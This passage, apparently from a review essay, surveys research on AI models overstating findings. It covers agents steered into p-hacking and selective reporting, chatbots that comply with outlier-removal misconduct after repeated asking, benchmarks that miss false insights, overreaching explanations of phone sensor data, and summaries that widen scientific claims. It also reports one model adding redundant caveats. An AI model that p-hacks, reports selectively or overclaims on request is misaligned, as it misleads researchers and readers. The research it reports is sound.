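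Refusals also depend on the model and the kind of misconduct requested. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* ("How far does generative AI refuse research misconduct?"), asked chatbots to remove outliers after seeing the results. Claude consistently refused, but ChatGPT complied in 30% of attempts and Gemini in more than 80%, so someone whose request is refused can often succeed by asking again. All three complied at least 75% of the time when asked to choose arbitrarily when to stop collecting data, a less obvious form of misconduct.

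Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how much instructions can change agents' conclusions, using 4,946 analyses by four models on three datasets about red cards, a trial of AI-assisted programming and US election surveys. Each agent received one of five framings. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting analyses, and the stronger one explicitly encouraged p-hacking. Each dataset had a fixed quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things.

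The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest encouragement than with the sceptical framing, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full record of each run and passed 67% of them. It rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and just over a fifth of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so many of the steered analyses looked methodologically sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models tested, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, which might partly reflect a preference for its own way of working.

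*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports larger effects from beliefs alone. Agents assigned different personas reached opposing conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between researchers with different ideologies. One possible reason for the difference from Bertran and colleagues is that a persona with political beliefs is a stronger instruction than a remark that a hypothesis is plausible.

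An agent can also reach the desired conclusion without changing the statistics. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post on coding agents, summarises an experiment in which a confirmatory framing raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same analysis but reported its results more selectively.

Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an agent's analysis also publish the exact prompts and the range of results from other reasonable analyses. That would make p-hacking easier to detect, but only if people disclosed every prompt they had tried.

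### Agents that attack their own findings

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes requiring authors to publish their best attempt to refute each claim. An agent that has found an association would look for other explanations, such as a biased sample or a measurement error, and run the checks most likely to make the association disappear. Authors would submit a runnable version of the analysis, which reviewers could attack with their own agents. Scientists have long known they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time they could spend on another paper. Agents can now produce both analyses and refutation attempts with very little effort, so there is less excuse for leaving the refutation attempts out.

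Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey to show how easily agents can produce conflicting results. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no correlation. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

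These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its estimate per 1 nmol/L. Converted to the first agent's unit, its 95% confidence interval is −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis is compatible with the effect in the first. Treating one as a discovery and the other as a refutation is an example of "dichotomania", McShane, Gal and Duhachek's term for the habit of dividing results into significant and not significant. The demonstration still shows that each agent could produce the headline result it was asked for.

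POPPER, a system for testing hypotheses with agents, addresses the problem of choosing the best of many tests. It converts p-values into *e-values*, which average at most 1 if there is no effect. An agent that runs tests in sequence can multiply their e-values. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs. The agent has to include unsuccessful tests in the product, so it gains nothing by picking the lowest p-value. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians, in much less time.

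But POPPER only analyses existing data, and reanalysis cannot correct some errors. Suppose older people are more likely to take a drug and to fall ill, and nobody recorded their ages. The association between the drug and illness is really in the data, so it would pass the Yes and Overlap checks, and an attacking agent might have no way to remove it. Fa and Culjak therefore argue that agents' findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. This rule is sensible for causal claims but would be too strict for purely descriptive ones, such as the share of survey respondents with low vitamin D.

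### How insight benchmarks score false claims

InsightBench, a widely used test of data analysis agents, compares an agent's statements with a list of expected insights and scores only how many of those insights the agent recovers. An agent can therefore add any number of false insights without lowering its score. Developers who want agents to make fewer unsupported claims need benchmarks that penalise such claims.

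In *InsightEval*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this and other faults in InsightBench. Their benchmark has 100 tables, each with ten expected insights. It measures *recall*, the average of how well each expected insight matches the agent's closest insight, and *precision*, the average of how well each of the agent's insights matches the closest expected one. An F1 score combines the two as 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

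Suppose an agent finds all ten insights on the expected list and adds ten false ones that match nothing on it. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 50% and its F1 score is about 67%. The false insights lower the F1 score, but so would ten true insights that were missing from the list.

InsightEval has a separate novelty score to credit true insights that the list omits. Three model judges review each unmatched insight, and it counts as correct if at least two accept it. The judges receive the goal, the table's schema and earlier insights, which are enough to decide whether a claim is plausible but often not whether it is true. If the judges accepted the ten false insights in the example, the agent's novelty score would rise from 50% to 100%.

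An agent based on DeepSeek-V3 gained the most from this second review, improving by 13.3%. Zhu, Song and colleagues suggest that agents with lower precision may compensate by being more creative. Some of their extra insights may also have been false but plausible enough to convince two judges. Adding shuffled tables to the benchmark would help distinguish these explanations, because the judges should reject every relation an agent reports in them.

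## Causes assigned to unusual days in phone sensor data

Shuffled data contains no real relation, but an unusual day in someone's life does have causes. A phone seldom records them. A student who slept four hours might have had an exam, a party or a noisy neighbour, and the sensor data could look the same in each case. A model that names one of these causes may therefore be guessing, even if it is right.

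In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (May 2026), Zhu and colleagues tested how models explain unusual days in phone sensor data. They define *epistemic overreach* as an explanation that implies more than the sensing evidence justifies. They distinguish it from hallucination because the explanation doesn't have to contain anything plainly false.

### Three days of records

Zhu and colleagues used records from 432 participants in three earlier studies, which followed US college students with automatic sensing and repeated questions about mood. StudentLife covers one term at Dartmouth, CollegeExperience several years there, and GLOBEM four years at the University of Washington.

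A day counted as anomalous if a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average. If the values follow a bell curve, about 16% of days meet this low threshold, or more than one a week. One published case is a night of six hours' sleep, 1.01 standard deviations below average. Many such days may be ordinary variation, but the models were told that the day deviated "substantially" and asked what may have contributed. Like the request for "the regularity" in a random series, the prompts' wording implies that there is something to find.

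The researchers sampled 829 of these days. For each one, the models received the student's usual values and the records for that day and the two before it, with one of three amounts of evidence:

- Core evidence consists of activity, sleep and mood, where available.
- Interaction evidence adds signals such as phone use, calls and nearby conversation.
- Contextual evidence also includes the student's own calendar, classes and deadlines in StudentLife, or location and the university's academic calendar in the other two datasets.

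Of the two prompts, the *open* one asked for an explanation with few restrictions. The *evidence-bounded* one told the model to use only the listed evidence, treat missing values as missing, separate observations from interpretations and hedge when the evidence was weak. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, answered every combination, producing 829 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 14,922 explanations.

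The open prompt also included reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted causal certainty. People who ask an assistant why they slept badly rarely add such reminders, so ordinary use might produce more overreach than the study found.

### The 16-item rubric

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The overreach score is the number of "yes" answers divided by 16. A score of 0.15 means 2.4 "yes" answers.

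The questions cover five dimensions, each scored separately. The last column shows the range of average scores across the three datasets with the open prompt.

| Dimension | Items | What the judge looked for | Average share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3 | An unsupported cause, an association treated as a cause, or a mechanism that nobody observed | 0.295–0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Overstated certainty, too little hedging, or a broad conclusion about the person from a few days | 0.232–0.263 |
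| Diagnosis | 3 | An unsupported condition, psychological state or serious health concern | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Ignored gaps, missing data treated as normal, or assumed circumstances | 0.017–0.035 |
| Time order | 4 | Events in the wrong order, or a cause that comes after its effect | Almost 0 |

The average overall scores with the open prompt were 0.168 for StudentLife, 0.139 for GLOBEM and 0.142 for CollegeExperience. The bounded prompt lowered them to 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090. The judge almost never flagged the four questions about time order, so an explanation that failed all the others would score only 0.75. The overall scores therefore understate how often explanations failed the other questions.

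Unsupported causes were the largest problem in every dataset, with average scores of 0.394 for StudentLife, 0.295 for GLOBEM and 0.325 for CollegeExperience. Since no explanation can score above 1 on a dimension, at least 39% of the StudentLife explanations had at least one flagged causal item. The true share could be much higher, because an explanation with one flagged item out of three scores only a third.

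The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept events in order. They then added a cause such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

### A Sunday with fourteen hours of sleep

One case from the paper's appendix concerns a StudentLife participant on Sunday, 21 April 2013. The student's activity score was extremely low, at 0.031, and recorded sleep was longer than usual, at 13.86 hours. Llama received the interaction evidence and the bounded prompt. It wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively, but suggested possible interpretations. The judge flagged five items, for a score of 0.312. They included an unsupported cause, a broad conclusion about the student and an inferred condition.

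The appendix paraphrases Llama's answer. The sentences below are an invented answer of the same kind, sorted by what the evidence can support.

| Sentence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You were much less active than usual." | Observed | The activity score is in the record. |
| "You slept for almost 14 hours." | Observed | The sleep figure is in the record, although it is an estimate from phone sensors. |
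| "Sleeping so long left you less time to be active." | Inferred | This is true as arithmetic, but about ten waking hours remained, so it does not explain such a low score. |
| "You may have been ill or exhausted." | Unknown | Long sleep and low activity are compatible with illness, but also with a lazy Sunday. |
| "You seem to be withdrawing from your normal routine." | Unknown | Three days cannot establish a trend, and withdrawal implies a motive that no sensor measured. |

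The student may also have left the phone on a desk, which would look like very little movement and possibly like sleep. A better answer would report the two observations, say that the record does not show their cause, and ask whether the student had been ill, resting or away from the phone, since the student probably knows.

A GLOBEM case suggests that the models also need to check the observations. The record listed an impossible 25.67 hours of sleep for one day and classified it as unusually little sleep. GPT-5-nano called the value anomalous, then proposed possible causes. The judge flagged the causes as unsupported, but none of the 16 items covers whether the model accepted an impossible measurement.

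### Why richer evidence did not reliably help

With the open prompt, giving models more information about the day did not consistently reduce speculation. The average score for StudentLife hardly changed, from 0.170 with core evidence to 0.168 with contextual evidence. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 for GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 for CollegeExperience. Llama accounts for most of both decreases. GPT-5-nano's scores were slightly higher with contextual evidence in all three datasets.

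Zhu and colleagues argue that rich data can make it possible to explain an unusual day plausibly without establishing the actual cause. If a student has a deadline on Friday, it is easy to blame Thursday's bad night on stress. Supporting that claim would require comparing the student's sleep before many deadlines with their sleep on other nights, and even then a late shift at work might explain the difference. Calendar entries and phone logs don't provide this comparison because they only add facts about the same three days.

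More measures also mean more coincidences. StudentLife's core evidence includes two measures besides the one being explained. If each measure independently has a 32% chance of being at least one standard deviation from its average on any day, the chance that at least one of these two looks unusual is about 54%. Interaction evidence adds conversation, phone use and ambient light, which raises the chance to about 85%. Real measures are not independent, but a model with more of them will usually have more candidate causes.

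The comparison between datasets is weaker evidence for this explanation. Zhu and colleagues attribute StudentLife's higher average partly to its personal academic records, which give models many details to build a story around. But StudentLife scored 0.170 before the models received any calendar or deadlines, about the same as the other datasets at that level. The gap with GLOBEM appeared when the models received interaction evidence, and the gap with CollegeExperience appeared when they received contextual evidence. Both gaps appeared mainly because Llama's scores fell sharply. Checking which signals the flagged claims mention would be a more direct test.

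### Evidence-bounded prompting

The effect of the bounded prompt depended heavily on the model. Each cell shows the average score with the open prompt, followed by the score with the bounded prompt.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
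| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

GPT-5-nano had the highest scores with the open prompt, but the bounded prompt reduced its flagged items from more than three per explanation to about 1.3. Qwen improved only slightly. Llama did worse with the bounded prompt in a few conditions. For GLOBEM with contextual evidence, its score rose by 51%, but only from 0.016 to 0.025, or from about 0.25 to 0.4 flagged items per explanation.

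Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama is more conservative and stays closer to the record. It may instead have often failed to explain anything. The rubric does not measure usefulness, so an answer that only lists numbers or misses the question can score a perfect 0. Results from *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to suspect that Llama failed in this way. The study gave 14 models ten-option questions about real data from wearable devices, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 19.6% correctly, when guessing would get 10%.

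The bounded prompt was also more permissive than the rubric. One of its rules prohibited claiming that X caused Y unless the data included both X and Y. A model could follow this rule and still attribute a low-activity day to a short night, since both are in the data. The judge would be right to flag that claim for treating an association as a cause. A stricter rule would allow a causal claim only if the evidence included a comparison that could support it. Better instructions might remove some of the remaining overreach.

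### How far to trust the scores

Two of the paper's co-authors independently applied the rubric to 100 explanations. They agreed 75.0% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach and 86.3% of the time on individual items. Their overall scores differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half items, and correlated at 0.817.

The correlation is strong, so the two co-authors mostly agreed on which explanations were worse. The item-level agreement is less impressive because most answers are "no". If both had flagged items at random at the judge's average rate of about 12%, they would still have agreed at least 79% of the time.

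These figures measure how often the co-authors agreed with each other, not how often either agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge that scored all the explanations. The judge's instructions required strict evaluation and ruled out common-sense assumptions that would help an explanation, so it may have flagged inferences that most people would accept. That would raise the scores for both prompts.

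The judge's input named the prompt behind each explanation, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. The judge might have graded answers from the stricter prompt more leniently because of these labels. This is unlikely to account for the whole effect, because Qwen's answers had the same labels and improved much less than GPT-5-nano's. Repeating the scoring with the labels hidden would be an easy way to settle the question.

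### Whether users want a guess

Zhu and colleagues argue that a hedge does not provide evidence, even though the prompts asked what *may* have contributed to an unusual day and "perhaps you were stressed" is a reasonable reply. If nothing in the record concerns stress, "may suggest stress" still implies that the data points to stress.

Their objection is convincing when a model attributes the guess to the data, but less so when the model clearly offers it as a possibility for the user to check. Users also want more than descriptions. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) lists wellness advice and symptoms among the main subjects people ask about, and an assistant can hardly give advice on bad sleep without considering its causes. BGR's *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* reports complaints about technically accurate but unhelpful insights, including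 one from a user who called the coach's long messages "obvious, outdated or just not useful".

Users can often check a guess about events, since they know whether they had an exam or a cold. They have a harder time checking a claim that they have been withdrawing socially or heading for burnout, and reading it might change how they remember the week. Research cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that model explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether the data support an explanation. Digital Trends' *Datamaxxing is the latest AI trend* reports that 60% of people who tested an AI advisor from Oura, a maker of health-tracking rings, felt it helped them understand their metrics, but an unsupported story could produce the same feeling. Zhu and colleagues did not test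 their explanations on users, so their study does not show whether people notice overreach or prefer the bounded answers.

### Larger models and commercial assistants

The study tested three models far smaller than the leading ones, so its scores should not be applied to larger models without a new test. Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about larger models. Their 4,084 questions cover 200 people with up to 500 days of records each, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 72.9% correctly.

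Some questions were about how strongly two measures were related in one person's data. For some pairs, such as steps and energy burned, a model could guess the answer from general knowledge. For others, such as resting heart rate and stress level, it had to read the data. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2% on the guessable pairs and 15.0% on the others, although the relations were equally strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2% and 94.2%, so not all large models have this weakness. Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code raised its accuracy on the whole benchmark from 51.2% to 71.3%.

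Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that each have a correct option, so their results cannot show whether a model would name a cause when the record does not establish one. A model that relies on what is typical of people in general could easily make that mistake, for example by blaming one person's bad night on stress.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a columnist gave ChatGPT Health 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked for a simple score for heart health and longevity. It gave him an F. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, while Claude's varied between C and B−. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the large swings. The test is only an indication of how commercial assistants behave, because it is one person's experience and he asked for a grade, which left little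 room for a cautious answer.

The columnist's doctor disagreed with the F and considered him at very low risk of a heart attack. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers found that these estimates can be 13% too low on average. His recorded resting heart rate also shifted whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the measurement changed rather than his heart, but ChatGPT treated it as a clear health signal. The doctor ordered more blood work, including a test for a heart disease risk factor that neither assistant had suggested checking.

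## Summaries that widen scientific findings

A model that summarises a scientific paper is given a conclusion and its stated limits and only has to preserve both, whereas a model that explains a bad night from phone data has to supply the cause itself. Researchers can therefore detect unsupported claims more easily in a summary, by comparing its wording with the paper's.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, made this comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from general medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of 100 full medical articles, each of which also had a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, written by human experts for clinicians.

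Two specialists classified the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if it contained even one broad claim about the results. As a check, a third researcher classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

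### Three ways to widen a finding

The first row below is an invented finding. The others show the three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for.

| Change | Wording |
|---|---|
| None (source) | Over 12 weeks, 62% of participants with insomnia slept longer when they took a daily walk. |
| Dropping the quantifier | People with insomnia sleep longer when they take a daily walk. |
| Past to present tense | 62% of people with insomnia sleep longer when they take a daily walk. |
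| Result to advice | People with insomnia should take a daily walk. |

Dropping "62%" produces a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category. It could mean that some, most or all people with insomnia sleep longer. Generics are also hard to refute. Clelland and Haigh (2025) point out in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that a single caesarean disproves "all women give birth vaginally" but not the generic "women give birth vaginally". Peters and Chin-Yee define generics as present-tense statements, so turning a finding into a generic usually also means putting it in the present tense.

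A result stated in the past tense covers only the people who took part, and changing it to the present tense extends it to people now. Turning the result into advice goes further, because a treatment can work and still be too risky or expensive to recommend.

Dropping the quantifier was the most common change. When simply asked for a summary, four older models dropped it in 6.5% to 26.5% of cases. Advice was rare. In 800 summaries, the models turned a result into advice 19 times and advice into a plain result 30 times.

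In one example from the study, the original abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide were better than placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added a claim about safety that the quoted conclusion does not make.

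### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
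| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They get these figures by subtracting the 20 generalised abstracts from the counts in the table. The lowest figure is for DeepSeek with the plain request (46 − 20), and the highest is for Llama 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 − 20).

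Subtracting in this way understates the problem for Llama 3.3. A summary can widen a conclusion only if the conclusion is restricted, and only 80 of the abstracts had a restricted conclusion. With the accuracy prompt, Llama 3.3 widened 73 of those 80, or 91%.

Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 were already generalised, which left much less room for widening. The number rose only to 91 in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. The high rates therefore apply to medical abstracts and might be lower in fields where authors write more broadly.

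Claude models stayed closest to their sources, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarising research. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model in the study. It wrote 40 generalised summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41, and both models doubled the number of generalised conclusions in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different from the abstracts (p = 0.047, against 0.064 for Claude), but neither result meets their threshold of 0.025, which was corrected for multiple tests.

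The paper also concludes that newer models tended to do worse. Newer versions of Llama and Claude did, with Claude's count rising from 19 to 31 to 40 over three versions, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o.

### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the human-written ones in Journal Watch. The chatbots' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University's announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes the chatbots as "nearly five times as likely" to generalise broadly, which loosely treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities.

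The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and it is close to "times as likely" only for rare events. Suppose 30% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation. Their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives the models odds of 2.08, a probability of about 68%, so they would be a little more than twice as likely to generalise. If the human rate were 5%, the model rate would be about 20%, or four times as high.

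Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities is more misleading when the odds ratio is large. For abstracts, the odds ratio for Llama 3.3 was 39. With the plain request, its share of generalised conclusions was 89%, about four and a half times the 20% in the medical abstracts. A 20% share can rise at most fivefold, so the odds ratio cannot mean that generalised conclusions were 39 times as likely.

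The figure of 4.85 is also an average of very different results. The odds ratios compared with Journal Watch, calculated from the paper's regression table, were about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Two thirds of the 600 article summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so a different mix of models would have produced a different average.

### Accuracy prompts and temperature

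Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a generalised conclusion, compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect was largest for DeepSeek, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less when asked for accuracy.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can think of little else, but they did not test this. Length is another possible explanation. If the accuracy prompt made a model write more sentences, its summary had more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim was enough for the summary to count as overgeneralized. Counting broad claims per sentence would help separate the two explanations.

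*Temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If 60% of summaries had generalised conclusions at 0.7, about 26% would have them at 0. But only 400 of the summaries of abstracts used a temperature of 0, and many chat applications do not let users change the setting.

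### Objections to counting broader wording as error

Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary was broader than its source, but did not assess whether the broader claims were true or justified. The university blurred this distinction when it announced that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that this makes the study a test of faithfulness to the text, which cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Some of the study's examples support him. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the population, the comparison with people who had no surgery and the cautious word "associated", but changed "was" to "is". Under the study's criteria, this is an overgeneralisation, as are the much more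 serious changes to the dulaglutide finding.

Grawitch also considers abstracts an unusually cautious standard, since authors interpret their results more freely in the discussion section. This may not be true of medicine. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of the same papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the main claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If the model's ratings are right, many of the medical summaries widened claims that were already among the strongest in the paper.

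A summary has to leave out detail, but it can do so without broadening the claim. "Most participants with insomnia slept longer with a daily walk" omits the percentage and the 12 weeks, and it is one word shorter than the generic in the table. The Journal Watch summaries also condensed long articles, and they were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad generalisations.

The comparison with Journal Watch is narrow, though, because experts write the publication for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers have stronger incentives to hype a finding and may overgeneralise more. Their result shows that three models made broader claims than careful specialists did, but not that models are worse than human science writers in general.

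Scientists overgeneralise too. In *Generalization bias in science* (2022), Peters, Krauss and Braganza draw on findings from cognitive science to argue that researchers do this automatically and often unintentionally, without first assessing how far their data generalise. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers extend a finding about particular models to AI as a class.

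Models may have learned to overgeneralise from this human tendency, but that does not excuse a summary that is broader than its source. The tendency also creates a gap in the method, because a summary that faithfully repeats a paper's own unsupported generalisation still passes.

### How readers interpret generics

Whether changing "was" to "is" matters depends partly on readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might", and participants rated it on five-point scales.

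Across all groups, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generic ones for how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. These differences are modest, but they show that wording affects how broadly readers interpret a finding. Participants also found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generic ones, so careful wording need not make a finding less convincing.

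The groups differed more. The table shows how their ratings of generics compared with those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

This strengthens the case against broad summaries for the public. A patient who reads that a drug "is effective" is more likely than a clinician to take the sentence at face value, because the clinician may mentally add the limits of the trial. Experts in other fields rated generic statements about as broadly as laypeople did, so scientific training alone may not help much.

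Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers make models summarise studies in the past tense. This would make the summaries more faithful, but it would not ensure that readers understand their limits. Laypeople in the later study still considered past-tense conclusions much more widely applicable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues suggest that models may write too many generics because they rate them so highly, but their data give mixed support for this. When asked for the best wording for a significant finding with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. DeepSeek rated generics as even more widely applicable than ChatGPT-5 did, but chose the generic wording in only 2 of 50 attempts. A model's rating of a sentence is therefore a poor guide to whether the model would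 write it.

### Why models accept generics

People accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested whether twelve models make such judgments in the same way as people. They started from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to human ratings of statements that attribute a property to a category:

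*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01(*P* × *C*)

*A* is how acceptable the statement is, from −3 to +3. *P* is prevalence, or how common the property is in the category, from 0 to 100. *C* is cue validity, or how strongly the property indicates that something belongs to the category, from −3 to +3.

When a property is rare (*P* = 10), raising *C* from −1 to 2 raises acceptability from about −2.5 to +0.7. When it is common (*P* = 90), the same change raises acceptability only from about 1.5 to 2.3. People therefore accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do, because carrying malaria is distinctive of mosquitoes. They might likewise accept "patients on this drug recover" when few do, as long as hardly anyone recovers without it.

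The models weighed prevalence against cue validity in roughly the same way, although the interaction was weaker. But a model's judgment of whether a generic was true usually best predicted whether the model accepted it. When Abassy and colleagues altered the internal activity associated with this judgment in six small models, the acceptability ratings changed as expected.

A summariser that works this way could widen a finding because the broader claim agrees with what it learned in training, whether or not the study supports it. In the reader study, DeepSeek often justified high ratings by citing established knowledge or consensus, which is consistent with this explanation. Even if the broader claim is true, a reader would wrongly credit it to the study. This explanation is a conjecture, because Abassy and colleagues used isolated statements, many of them everyday ones about animals and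 objects, and did not ask the models to summarise anything.

### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the 2025 study date from early that year, and nobody appears to have repeated it with models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalisation. He tested only one paper and rightly calls the result anecdotal.

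Overstatement persists in related tasks. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems, including ones based on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and found claims stronger than the cited evidence in reports by all seven.

Some recent models also make the opposite error, narrowing findings too much. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) asked twelve models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. A model judge produced these counts, and other judges agreed less well on which claims GPT-6 Astra had retracted.

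Many of the retractions were justified. Two PhD students checked a sample of revisions, produced with a stronger prompt about reviewers' concerns, against the full papers. There was no case in which both thought GPT-6 Astra had retracted a supported claim. The extra caveats were less useful. The students checked 60, most of them written by GPT-6 Astra, and both considered 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

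GPT-6 Astra also added many unsupported caveats when Liao and colleagues asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, but almost none when they asked it to polish the text. In Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study, asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader. The tasks are too different to show that newer models now narrow findings instead of widening them, but a new test of summaries should count both kinds of error. Peters and Chin-Yee's method already does this, and each of the six newer models in their study narrowed at most seven of 100 medical abstracts under every prompt.

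## Themes and conclusions drawn from many documents

Readers can compare a summary of a paper's finding with the original sentence to see whether the summary is too broad, but a conclusion drawn from many documents usually has no original sentence. If a model's summary of a hundred interviews includes the claim that staff distrust their managers, that claim is about the whole collection, and no single passage can confirm or refute it.

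Suppose a hospital interviews ten nurses about a new scheduling app, and a model reports the theme "Nurses experience the app as surveillance." It includes two quotations:

> It's like having a supervisor in my pocket.

> I feel watched from the moment I clock in.

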